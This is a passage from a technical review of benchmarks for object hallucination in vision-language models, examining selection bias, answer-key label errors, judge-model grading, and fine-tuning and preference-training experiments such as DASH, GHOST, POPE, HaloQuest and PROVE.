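Selecting items because certain models fail on them also distorts comparisons between models. For example, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL-72B had the lowest transfer rates of all the models tested. Yet both would get a true negative rate of zero on DASH-B, because it includes an image without the object only if both models wrongly detected the object in it. Augustin and colleagues therefore leave these two models out of the results. They also warn that the scores of the three original target models are biased.

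The distortion extends to models that had no part in the selection. Suppose a filter model and a new model both fail on a share p of all items, and let κ be the item-level agreement between their errors. Among the items on which the filter model fails, the new model's error rate is

$$P(\text{new model fails} \mid \text{filter model fails}) = p + \kappa\,(1 - p)$$

If p is 10%, a new model with a κ of 0.5 gets 55% of the selected items wrong, while one with a κ of 0.1 gets 19% wrong. The two models have the same overall error rate, and the second looks far better only because its mistakes are less like the filter model's. GPT-4o-mini's high score on DASH-B could come from better vision, less similarity to the filter models, or both.

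Researchers have seen this problem with text. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to filter easy questions out of existing tests. Stronger filter models made the tests harder, but the ranking of the tested models was sometimes unstable and depended heavily on the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the questions with the least reliable answers. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell more than the others' did.

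GHOST's transfer table shows a mild version of the same instability. Of the four models that were never targets, Llama 3.2 was the second most resistant to images made for Qwen2.5-VL and for LLaVA-1.6, but the least resistant to images made for GLM-4.1V. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most resistant every time, so its lead is more credible than if it had been measured with only one target.

Requiring failures from two unrelated models, as DASH-B does, helps filter out failures peculiar to one model, but it doesn't make the test neutral. A fairer benchmark could sample new images on the topics of the clusters that DASH finds, without checking whether any model fails on them. The test would be easier, but its error rates would describe a definable set of images.

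### Failures that originate in the image

DASH and GHOST keep the question fixed and search for an image, so they mostly find failures that something in the image triggers. How closely these failures match the hallucinations that occur in ordinary use depends partly on how many of those have a visual cause. Many researchers blame language priors, a model's expectations about which words and objects go together. Several papers from 2026 disagree about how much of the problem these priors explain.

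In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in short yes/no answers often arise in the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, the image and text embeddings had an average similarity of 0.158 for correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image influenced the answer. When the object asked about was absent, the influence was more concentrated for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, as we would expect if the model had mistaken a particular region for the object, such as a banana's stem for a knife.

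Those results are correlations, so Xu and colleagues also changed the visual input. Noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder reduced LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, and a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. Vision quality therefore affects the score, but blurry images also make a model overlook objects that are present, so the drop doesn't measure hallucination alone.

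They also found that tiny changes to the pixels are enough to flip a model's answer, and concluded that many images lie close to the boundary between a correct answer and a hallucination. This again shows only that such changes exist. Noise designed for one model, however small, is unlikely to occur in a photograph.

*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) uses 10,791 questions about attributes to compare two possible predictors of false "yes" answers: the model's leaning towards "yes" without a real image, and the signal from the image. The visual signal predicted the errors better, but the comparison is a little unfair because anything measured with the image present should track the answer about that image more closely. The leaning without a real image predicted errors about colour but not about material.

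*NoLan* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence that some hallucinations come from language priors rather than the vision encoder. It suppresses those priors while the model generates text, without changing the encoder. On adversarial POPE-style questions about photographs from another dataset, GQA, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 81.2%. Such a large gain would be unlikely if the encoder had simply failed to capture what was in the images.

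Both causes probably contribute, to degrees that depend on the model. *DO-Bench* (2026) separately varies the strength of the misleading context and the visibility of the evidence within the same scene. It finds that larger models and better encoders often improve perception, but the tendency to answer from expectation rather than from the image can persist and differs greatly between model families. DASH's transfer results fit this. Replacing the vision encoder in Prismatic changed the average transfer rate from 60% to 43%. Replacing the language model in LLaVA-NeXT while keeping the same vision encoder changed the rate from 49% to 26% on images found for PaliGemma using descriptions.

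A model that hallucinates mainly because of learned associations could therefore do well on GHOST's images and still mention objects that aren't there in everyday descriptions. A search would have to vary the question and the surrounding context, as well as the image, to detect this.

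## Human checks of the answer key and the grading

DASH and GHOST rely on an object detector to confirm that an object is absent from an image. If the detector misses a leopard and the model reports it, the model is right but the study records a hallucination. Every test in this field has a version of this problem, because an answer marked wrong is a hallucination only if the answer key is correct.

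Answer keys contain different errors depending on how they were made. People who label photographs miss small or half-hidden objects. Image generators leave out objects named in the prompt and add others. Object detectors fail on unusual versions of an object, such as a plush mouse. Some questions have no agreed answer, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear. Researchers measure how often these problems occur by having people look at the images again.

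### Label errors in POPE's photographs

For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-label all 500 photographs in POPE by consensus, with "ambiguous" as a third option beside "yes" and "no".

| Answer in POPE's key | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same questions in all versions) | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| "No", random version | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| "No", popular version | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
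| "No", adversarial version | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| "No", all versions | 94.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels are for objects that look similar to something in the image, such as "motorcycle" for a scooter or "broccoli" for parsley. The wrong "no" labels are mostly for objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The adversarial version has more doubtful "no" labels than the random one, probably because it asks about objects that usually appear in such scenes, which are more likely to be present but unnoticed.

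Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 open models with both keys, leaving out the ambiguous items from the corrected one. The models' answers were the same, but their ranking by F1 score changed completely:

| Model | Rank, old key → corrected key | F1, old key → corrected key (%) | "Yes" answers on POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 → 10 | 90.1 → 91.3 | 54.0 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 → 1 | 89.9 → 94.2 | 46.0 |
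| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 7 → 16 | 89.3 → 89.8 | 52.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 2 | 88.7 → 94.1 | 43.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 → 4 | 87.4 → 92.9 | 41.2 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about zero. The models' scores on the old key were all within 4.4 points of each other, so small changes could reorder them. The reordering was consistent, though, with models that often answer "yes" falling and more cautious models rising.

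The old answer key counted some hallucinations as correct. Since 9.3% of its "yes" labels are wrong, a model with perfect vision could match at most 90.7% of them. InternVL2.5-26B matched 93.5%, so at least about 40 of its 1,402 answers marked correct reported an object that wasn't there.

The ranking by true negative rate hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two keys, calculated from the published counts of false "yes" answers. So POPE's label errors badly distort its main metric but barely affect the ranking of models by how often they report absent objects. This is another reason to prefer the true negative rate, including when researchers use POPE to validate a synthetic test.

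### Why label errors pile up among apparent hallucinations

A key that is wrong for only 1.7% of "no" items can be wrong for a much larger share of the answers it counts as hallucinations. PaliGemma, an open model from Google, answered "yes" to 137 of POPE's 4,500 "no" questions, an apparent hallucination rate of 3.0%. Augustin and colleagues checked those 137 photographs and found that 35 (25.5%) did show the object and 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous. That leaves 71 clear hallucinations, or about 1.6% of the questions.

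Wrong labels were therefore 15 times as common among the apparent hallucinations as among all "no" items. Bayes' rule explains why. Let e be the share of "no" items that do show the object, v the probability that the model reports such an object, and h the probability that it reports an object that is absent. Then

$$P(\text{key wrong} \mid \text{model answers "yes"}) = \frac{e\,v}{e\,v + (1-e)\,h}$$

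Combining the two audits, about 76 of the 4,500 "no" items show the object, and PaliGemma reported it in 35 of them, so v is about 46%. (It is this low because these are mostly objects that human labellers missed too.) With e and v fixed at these values, the share of label errors among apparent hallucinations depends on how good the model is:

| Model's true rate of reporting absent objects, h (%) | Apparent hallucinations that are label errors (%) |
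|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 73 |

For a weak model, label errors are a nuisance. For a very good one, they make up most of what the test measures.

Selecting items on which models fail raises the share with a wrong key. Suppose 2% of the items keyed "no" actually show the object, and each model reports an object 90% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. If a benchmark keeps the items on which one model answers "yes", 27% of them have a wrong key. If it requires a "yes" from two models with independent errors, 87% do, because two models are far more likely to both report an object that is present than one that is absent. Real models share some of their mistakes, so the increase would be smaller in practice. But DASH-B, which selects images in this way, would be hard to trust without its human check.

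Re-checking only the failures can lower the measured hallucination rate but never raise it, because it misses hallucinations that the old key marked as correct. RePOPE's corrected labels also catch these, and PaliGemma's count of false "yes" answers on the random version of POPE rose from 11 to 34. Together, the two audits imply that PaliGemma reported about 29 of the 139 objects that POPE's key wrongly lists as present, such as scooters labelled as motorcycles. Its hallucination rate was about 21% on these lookalikes, compared with 1.7% on the other absent objects, so the lookalikes may be the best hallucination test in POPE.

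### Checks of searched and optimised images

To audit DASH, Augustin and colleagues picked ten random images for each of its 380 objects from those the optimised search had found for PaliGemma. Of these roughly 3,800 images, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. DASH's labels came from a detector, but they were much more accurate than those for the 137 apparent hallucinations from POPE, partly because DASH used a strict detector threshold.

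Most objects had no errors. The mistakes came mainly from a few categories in which the detector failed systematically. It didn't count trucks or vans as cars, and it overlooked painted eggs and some plainly visible taps. Many ambiguous cases came from the object's name. For example, "glasses" means eyewear in one of the source datasets, but the images often showed drinking glasses. In other cases the picture was too blurred to tell a barn from a house.

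Sampling ten images per object gives a category with 20 images the same weight as one with 2,000, so 5.2% is an average over objects. Because errors cluster by category, the share among all 221,700 images could be quite different.

A 5% error rate also matters more for models that rarely answer "yes". Llama 3.2 Vision answered "yes" to about 10% of these images. If 5.2% of the images contain the object and the model recognises it 80% of the time, as it does in ordinary images, then about 4 of those 10 percentage points are correct answers. LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna answered "yes" to 43%, so the same correction removes only about a tenth of its "yes" answers. DASH's transfer rates therefore probably understate how much better the strongest models are.

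Human checks matter more for GHOST's images because its search pushes a picture towards something that resembles the object. Yazdan Parast and colleagues showed 40 volunteers a random sample of the successful images and collected about 3,200 votes on whether the object was there. The volunteers judged the object absent 86.3% of the time for images made for Qwen2.5-VL and 89.0% for those made for LLaVA-1.6.

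Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare these figures with the 87% of DASH's images that were clearly free of the object, but GHOST's figures are shares of votes, not of images. DASH also counted borderline images separately, while GHOST's volunteers could only answer "yes" or "no". With about three votes per image, 13.7% "yes" votes could mean that every voter saw the object in 13.7% of the images, or that only one of three did in 41% of them.

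The study did include a useful control. A fifth of the pictures that each volunteer saw came from the same generator but were made from photographs containing the object. People answered "yes" to only 91.2% of these, so either they missed some objects or the generator had failed to draw them. If q is the true share of GHOST images with the object and f is how often people report an object that isn't there, then

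$$\text{"yes" rate} = 0.912\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

For the Qwen2.5-VL images, q is 15% if f is zero and 12% if f is 3%. The value of f is unknown because there were no control images known to lack the object.

The volunteers also didn't see the images made for GLM-4.1V. For that model, the search gave a weight of 0.5 to keeping the object out of the picture, compared with 15 for the other two models, so those images may well contain the object more often.

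### Grading by a judge model

Even with a perfect key, free-form answers have to be checked against it, and researchers increasingly use a language model to do this. HaloQuest used Google's Gemini, which extracted the main point of the model's answer and of the correct answer, then checked whether they agreed. Wang and colleagues found that this grader matched human verdicts 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a simple prompt. Across models, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.99.

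Both numbers are less impressive than they look. Most of the models did so badly on HaloQuest that a grader marking every answer wrong would have agreed with people roughly three quarters of the time. The wide range of abilities described earlier also raises the correlation.

A bigger problem for comparing photographs with generated images is that a grader can agree with people on most answers and still be biased towards one type of image. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on both types. The grader wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers about photographs and 10% of those about generated images, perhaps because odd scenes lead to longer and more hedged answers. The model then scores 68.6% on photographs and 63.0% on generated images, a 5.6-point gap caused by grading errors. If the two sets are the same size, the grader still agrees with people on 95.8% of answers.

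HaloQuest's published scores show why this is a practical concern:

| Model | Generated images: human grading → Gemini (% correct) | Photographs: human grading → Gemini (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.7 → 78.3 | 78.7 → 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.8 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 62.2 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 → 61.1 | 60.6 → 61.4 |
| BEiT-3 | 41.2 → 44.3 | 26.3 → 32.3 |

Human graders scored Gemini 1.5 Pro higher on photographs and GPT-4 higher on generated images. The automatic grader's scores showed the reverse. Each gap is only a handful of answers, so neither set of scores is firm evidence about the models. But a researcher with only the automatic scores could not know that the direction of the gap depended on the grader. Researchers need to measure agreement between human and automatic grading separately for each image source, and ideally for each model.

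The grader may also have favoured models from its own family. Across the full test, it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 1.8 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 4.9, which widened Gemini's lead from 8.0 points to 14.7.

Wang and colleagues also looked into the cases where people and the grader disagreed. They found a few mistakes in the answer key and corrected them.

### PVFH-Bench's audit and its second judge

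Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited both the answer key and the grader of a more recent benchmark, *PVFH-Bench*, which tests whether a misleading question can make a model describe an absent object that resembles something in the picture. For each of 258 COCO photographs, the model Qwen3.5-Plus named a visible object and an absent lookalike, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The hardest questions presuppose that the lookalike is present ("Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?"), and the correct response is to reject the premise. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-Flash, graded the answers.

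The audit used 200 responses, 50 for each of the benchmark's four question types. After removing duplicates, the auditors found that 41 of 43 labels for visible objects and 113 of 114 labels for absent objects were correct. They also graded the 200 responses without seeing the automatic verdicts and agreed with 95.5% of them.

The answer key seems good enough for this test. Without reasoning, ten models failed on 55% of the hardest questions on average, so an error rate of about 1% in the labels for absent objects could explain very few of the failures. When asked directly whether the lookalike was in the picture, Qwen3.5-Plus answered incorrectly about 20% of the time, even though it had chosen those objects itself because they were absent. Without the human check, these errors could have suggested that the key was unreliable.

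The grading is less reliable. Agreement on the hardest questions was 92%, but this is based on only 50 responses, so the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 97%. When Wang, Cui and colleagues regraded everything with GPT-5.4-mini, most scores barely changed, but Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the hardest questions fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, moving it from second place to fourth.

Seed-2.0-Lite often answered that the object was absent but still gave a position, either for a similar visible object or for where the absent one would have been. The two judges disagreed about these answers, which Qwen3.5-Flash tended to accept and GPT-5.4-mini more often rejected. An answer that corrects "magazine" to "newspaper" and locates the newspaper isn't a hallucination by the definition used here, but it is debatable whether giving a position for an object just described as absent is one.

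The human audit was too small to catch this. The 14-point drop corresponds to about 37 of Seed-2.0-Lite's 258 answers. If the 50 audited responses were split evenly among ten models, five came from Seed-2.0-Lite, and we would expect fewer than one of those to be disputed.

### Questions that a program can verify

Judge models also make mistakes because they have too little information about the image. If a model reports four labradoodle puppies and the judge has only a caption about four puppies on a rug, the judge may penalise the breed even though it is correct. *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, tries to avoid this with PROVE, a benchmark in which a program checks both the questions and the answers.

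They started from 5,000 photographs with very detailed captions by people, averaging 136 words. A language model had already turned each caption into a scene graph, a structured list of objects, attributes and relations. The rest of the construction has three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 10 to 15 questions with answers for each photograph. For each one, it also writes a short Python program that looks up the answer in the scene graph.
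2. The benchmark drops a question if its program crashes (18.3% of cases) or returns a different answer (9.8%).
3. Further filters remove trivial, ambiguous or duplicate questions, and questions whose answers an image-checking model doesn't support. About half of the remaining questions go at this stage, which leaves 10,600.

Three annotators then each checked 170 of the questions. By majority vote, 98.2% of the answers were correct and 95.9% of the questions were relevant.

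That is an excellent error rate for a key written by a language model, but the program only checks that an answer is consistent with the caption, so it will miss errors that come from the caption itself. A caption is also a poor basis for questions about absent objects, such as POPE's "no" items, because even 136 words leave out much of what is in a photograph. The method is therefore better suited to questions about things the caption describes. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that it also excludes questions that are hard to verify, so the benchmark may miss some cases where models hallucinate.

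To grade an answer, PROVE breaks it into separate claims. Its truthfulness score is the share of those claims that either the scene graph or the image supports, with a second model checking the image. A separate helpfulness score measures how much of the correct answer the model gave. These are the correlations with human ratings:

| Grader | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PROVE | 0.81 | 0.57 |
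| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Prometheus-2 as judge | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.41 | 0.20 |

PROVE does clearly better than these judges, which are all fairly small by current standards. But its truthfulness score, the one that matters for hallucination, is the weaker of its two scores. It overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average, mainly because the image check accepted false claims. Without the image check, it underestimated truthfulness by 15% and the correlation fell to 0.39. The twelve models tested had truthfulness scores between 82.2 and 87.3, a range smaller than the average error, so their ranking is reliable only if the error is about the same for all of them.

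PROVE can give a false claim credit for truthfulness because it compares claims by how similar their wording is, and two statements about the time on a watch are similar even if the times differ. In one example, a photograph shows a pocket watch at 8:30. GPT-4o read it as 10:10 and LLaVA-1.5 as 12:00, and their answers got truthfulness scores of 75 and 77 out of 100.

### What an audit should report

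An audit should report its sampling method and sample size for each image source. One wrong label in 114, as in PVFH-Bench, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. If 2% of the labels are wrong for photographs and 6% for generated images, a study needs to check about 370 items from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The people who check the answer key shouldn't know what the model answered or whether the item counted as a failure. Someone who knows that every image in a set is supposed to show a hallucination expects the object to be absent and may stop looking for it. PVFH-Bench's auditors graded responses without seeing the automatic verdict, and GHOST's volunteers saw a mixture of test and control images. Controls should include images both with and without the object.

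Ambiguous cases need their own category, and an evaluation should report results with and without them. PaliGemma's hallucination rate on POPE's "no" questions is 1.6% if none of the ambiguous cases count as hallucinations and 2.3% if all do. Individual votes are more informative than a consensus, because a label that two people agreed on immediately is more reliable than one they had to argue about.

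Finally, the audit should give the error rate among the items the model apparently failed, since this can be many times the overall rate. If a strong model fails 100 of 5,000 items, people can re-check every failure in an afternoon. The audit should also include a sample of apparent successes, since these include hallucinations that were marked correct, like the misread scooters.

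## Fine-tuning experiments, and how training data differs from test data

An accurate answer key shows that a model hallucinated on a synthetic image, but not that it would hallucinate on a photograph for the same reason. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset, can provide evidence about this. If a model is fine-tuned on generated images that made it hallucinate, and it then hallucinates less on photographs, the two kinds of error probably have a common cause, such as a tendency to identify any blade-shaped object as a knife.

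Two problems weaken the argument in practice. Training can make a model more cautious about everything, which lowers its hallucination rate on photographs regardless of what caused the errors. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have trained the model too little or on unhelpful examples.

### HaloQuest: similar gains on both kinds of image

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the VQA v2 dataset and then trained them further on a mixture of VQA v2 and HaloQuest's 7,140 training questions. About 58% of those questions are about generated images. Adding HaloQuest raised the models' accuracy on its test set by 16 to 23 points, and their accuracy on VQA v2 stayed the same or rose slightly.

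The gains were about equally large on the two kinds of image. The table compares the original models, without any fine-tuning, with the versions trained on both datasets:

| Model | Generated images (% correct) | Photographs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 (8B) | 11.5 → 36.6 | 9.7 → 29.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl1 (7B) | 11.3 → 27.4 | 6.9 → 23.0 |
| MiniGPT4 (7B) | 18.1 → 27.4 | 18.0 → 25.4 |
| MiniGPT4 (13B) | 18.2 → 33.3 | 18.9 → 39.7 |

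The average gain was 16.4 points on generated images and 15.9 on photographs. But the training set contained nearly 3,000 questions about photographs, so the generated images may have contributed little to the gain on photographs. Testing this would require training one copy of each model on the generated images alone and another on the photographs alone.

Some of the improvement is probably a learned habit of rejecting questions. The average gain was 19 points on false-premise questions and 17 on questions with insufficient context, and the correct answer to both types is a kind of refusal. But the average gain was still 12 points on visually challenging questions, where refusing doesn't help, so the models learned something else as well.

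POPE is a better check because its questions have a different format. Wang and colleagues ran it on photographs from another collection, Visual Genome. MiniGPT4's accuracy rose from 72% to 80% on the random version and from 63% to 69% on the adversarial one. If half of the correct answers are "yes", as is usual for POPE, the accuracy A and the F1 score F determine the share of present objects that the model recognises:

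$$\text{share recognised} = \frac{F\,(1-A)}{1-F}$$

On the random version, this share stayed at about 75%, while the true negative rate rose from roughly 68% to 85%. On the adversarial version, the true negative rate rose from about 57% to 66%, again with no loss on present objects. A general shift towards "no" can't explain these results, because it would also have lowered accuracy on present objects. The figures could be off by a few points because the published scores have only two decimals.

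Training on VQA v2's many yes/no questions about photographs could account for part of the gain, though, if the "baseline" in the POPE comparison had not had the same training. Visual Genome's photographs, like VQA v2's, come from COCO, so some of them may have appeared in the VQA v2 training data.

### GHOST: a gain on POPE that may not be about hallucination

For GHOST, Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 images covering ten kinds of object. For each kind, they used 150 of the optimised images, with "no" as the answer, and 150 ordinary generated images that showed the object, with "yes" as the answer. If the "yes" examples had been real photographs, the model could have learned to say "no" to anything that looked synthetic.

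| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, random version | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Hallucinated share of objects mentioned (%) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| VQA v2 (% correct) | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Similarity to human captions | 72.8 | 71.5 |

The first three rows use photographs, as the argument from training requires, but the POPE score may have risen mainly because the model recognised more objects that were present. Good models nearly always reject the absent objects in the random version of POPE. Qwen-VL, an older model from the same family, rejected 98% of them in Gao and colleagues' tests. If Qwen2.5-VL did as well before fine-tuning, it made only about 30 mistakes on the 1,500 absent objects. A gain of 4.5 points in accuracy is 135 more correct answers, so at least 105 of those would have to involve present objects. The "yes" examples could easily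 have taught the model to recognise more present objects, which has nothing to do with hallucination.

This is a guess, because the researchers report only the combined score. Separate figures for present and absent objects would show whether it is right. They also trained several configurations and kept the one that did best on POPE. This favours a configuration whose balance between "yes" and "no" happens to suit POPE, which makes the gain look larger than it would on a fresh test.

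The caption results are more relevant because the model isn't asked about a particular object. But the first measure's drop from about 38 of 1,000 captions to 29 could well be chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 8 if we treat the two counts as independent. Yazdan Parast and colleagues call the experiment a "small toy setup", and we should read its results as such.

### DASH: training on retrieved images

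By contrast, DASH's training images come from the web rather than from a generator. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on 200 images without each object and 400 with it. They held back one cluster of failures per object for testing and kept all DASH-B images out of the training set.

The first attempt shows how easily fine-tuning can bias a model towards answering "no". The fine-tuned model answered correctly on 77.7% of the held-out images. The score before fine-tuning was 0%, since DASH had kept only images that fooled PaliGemma. But the model's recognition of objects that were present, averaged over three datasets, fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. Most of the drop was on Objects365, where objects are often small, whereas the retrieved "yes" examples showed them prominently.

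Augustin and colleagues then replaced the "yes" examples for those objects with images from Objects365. Recognition rose to 85.1%, above the original level, but accuracy on the held-out clusters fell to 57.6%. Some of the first attempt's apparent success therefore came from the model answering "no" too often.

The second version's accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. Its true negative rate rose from 26.4% to 45.9%, and its recognition rate for objects that were present rose from 86.4% to 90.0%, which seems to rule out a simple shift towards answering "no". However, another table in the same study gives the original model the same true negative rate but a recognition rate of 97.7% and an accuracy of 62.0%. If those figures are right, accuracy rose by only 6 points, and the model became worse at recognising objects that were present.

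Accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, but this is weak evidence against the training. Before the training, PaliGemma wrongly answered "yes" to only about 3% of POPE's "no" questions, so fixing all of those errors would have raised its accuracy by just 1.5 points.

DASH shows that training on real failures can reduce other real failures of the same kind, but it can't show whether training on synthetic failures would have worked as well. Augustin and colleagues could test this by training one copy of PaliGemma on the optimised query images and another on the photographs those queries retrieved.

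### Other explanations for the gains

A more cautious model says "no" more often about everything. One way to separate caution from better perception is a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone:

$$d' = z(\text{share of present objects recognised}) - z(\text{share of absent objects reported})$$

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model only raises its threshold for saying "yes", both terms fall by the same amount and d′ does not change, assuming the model's internal evidence follows normal curves of equal width. MiniGPT4's d′ on the random version of POPE rose from about 1.2 to 1.7 after the HaloQuest training, which suggests better discrimination. PaliGemma's d′ on DASH-B rose from 0.5 to 1.2 with the first set of baseline figures but fell from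 1.4 to 1.2 with the second, so whether DASH's training improved perception depends on which table is right.

The question format is another possible explanation. GHOST's training questions used POPE's wording, "Is there a ... in the image?", and were about objects that POPE also covers. A model can get better at answering that question without describing pictures more accurately. Researchers can check this by testing the model with new wordings and free-form descriptions. They can also train a control copy on the same questions with the images shuffled, so that it can learn only the format.

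Shared image style between training and test data can explain only some of the gains from fine-tuning. A model that learns to distrust synthetic images does better on tests that use them, but this can't help it on POPE, which uses photographs. Such distrust can explain part of HaloQuest's gain on generated images, and testing on images from a generator not used for the training data would show how much.

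None of these checks shows whether the *failures* were useful. GHOST's optimised images may have worked no better than any other generated pictures without the object. An easy control would be to replace the optimised images with plain regenerations of the same starting photographs, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. If both versions reduce hallucination equally on photographs, the experiment provides no evidence that failures on optimised images share a cause with real errors.

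### Preference data and why it can be unrepresentative

Alignment here means training a model to give the kind of answer people want. It often uses preference data, pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same question about the same image. To reduce hallucination, the better answer should describe only what is in the image, and the worse one should include something that isn't.

The usual training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a question and image x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it minimises

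$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Only the contrast between the two answers matters.

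Preference data is therefore deliberately unrepresentative. Suppose a model hallucinates in 10% of its descriptions, and researchers sample eight descriptions of each image. If the errors are independent, 57% of images get at least one description with a hallucination and one without. The researchers keep one of each for these images and discard the rest, so half of the descriptions in the final dataset contain a hallucination. This is fine for training, but it is five times the model's actual error rate.

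### Preference pairs from generated images

Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024), in *Synth-Align*, built preference data from generated images in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes prompts on ten topics, such as art, transport and weather.
2. Stable Diffusion 3 draws four versions of each prompt, and a model trained on human ratings of images picks the best.
3. GPT-4o writes a question about the chosen image, and several open vision-language models answer it.
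4. A second scoring model rates the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest and lowest become the pair.

The scoring model in step 4 works on text, so it can't check an answer against the picture. In one published pair about a ceramic vase, both answers describe the blue-green glaze and the wave-like lines, and the worse one's main fault is repetition. Such a pair can teach a model to write more concisely, but it would be useless for testing hallucination.

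Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs had mixed results. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions graded by GPT-4, the hallucination rate fell from 51% to 25%. Accuracy on VizWiz, the photographs and questions from blind people, rose from 50.0% to 55.3%. But the share of hallucinated objects on AMBER barely changed, from 7.7% to 7.5%. On Object HalBench, another test of image descriptions, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 66.8% to 40.7%, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated almost doubled, from 12.7% to 24.8%. This could happen if the descriptions mentioned far fewer objects, but the model's coverage of AMBER's objects fell by only two points, so a difference in how the scores were calculated may be more likely.

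POPE accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.6%, and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) rose from 89.1% to 97.8%. These figures imply that the true negative rate (the share of absent objects correctly answered "no") rose from about 90% to 98%, while recognition of present objects fell from 82% to 77%. The model became more cautious about answering "yes", but it also got better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, with d′ rising from about 2.2 to 2.8. The implied figures are approximate because the baseline's accuracy and precision may come from different versions of POPE.

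The benefit was smaller for a stronger model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. Training it on 9,000 pairs made it worse on both Object HalBench measures, but training it on 12,000 pairs made it slightly better than the original.

### Whose mistakes make the best training data?

The worse answer in a pair can be an invented mistake or one that the model made itself. This bears on the validity of invented test items, because training on invented errors should reduce natural ones if the two have the same cause. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, compared existing methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, tested the same ones. The figures are the share of AMBER descriptions with at least one hallucination:

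| Preference pairs | Yang and colleagues (%) | Nam and Jeong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Errors inserted into correct answers (POVID) | 34.3 | 28.7 |
| The model's answers and corrected versions (HA-DPO) | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge (RLAIF-V) | 16.2 | 15.8 |

The two studies disagree about how much the first two methods help, but in both, pairs made entirely from the model's own answers work far better. Inserted errors seem to be a poor substitute for errors the model makes itself. The methods differ in their questions, judges and training settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' source.

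Yang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the cause of the errors. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so an answer that the starting model would almost never give is hard to learn. Their measurements support this. They took 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected, and ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability the model assigned to them. They also argue that an answer can't be learned at all if its starting probability is close to zero, which is too strong, since a language model gives every text some probability.

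Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the corrected answers first and then apply DPO. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced the AMBER hallucination rate from 34.7% to 22.6%, fine-tuning alone reduced it to 23.2%, and the two together reduced it to 11.6%. If each step had removed the same proportion of errors in combination as it did alone, we would expect a rate of about 15%. The combination did better than that, but much of the improvement comes from training twice.

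The model's greater caution also explains part of the improvement. On the adversarial version of POPE, Yang and colleagues' published scores imply that the share of absent objects the model correctly identified as absent rose from about 90% to 97%, while the share of present objects it recognized fell from 80% to 68%. They acknowledge that the model says "yes" less often and leaves out some details.

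Nam and Jeong's method, ViPSy, uses the model's own answers but steers them with generated images. The model captions a photograph several times, and an image generator makes an image from each caption. A larger model lists what the generated images have in common with the photograph. The original model uses this list as a hint to write eight new descriptions, and the larger model picks the best and worst. Training uses the photograph without the hint, so the generated images never enter the training data.

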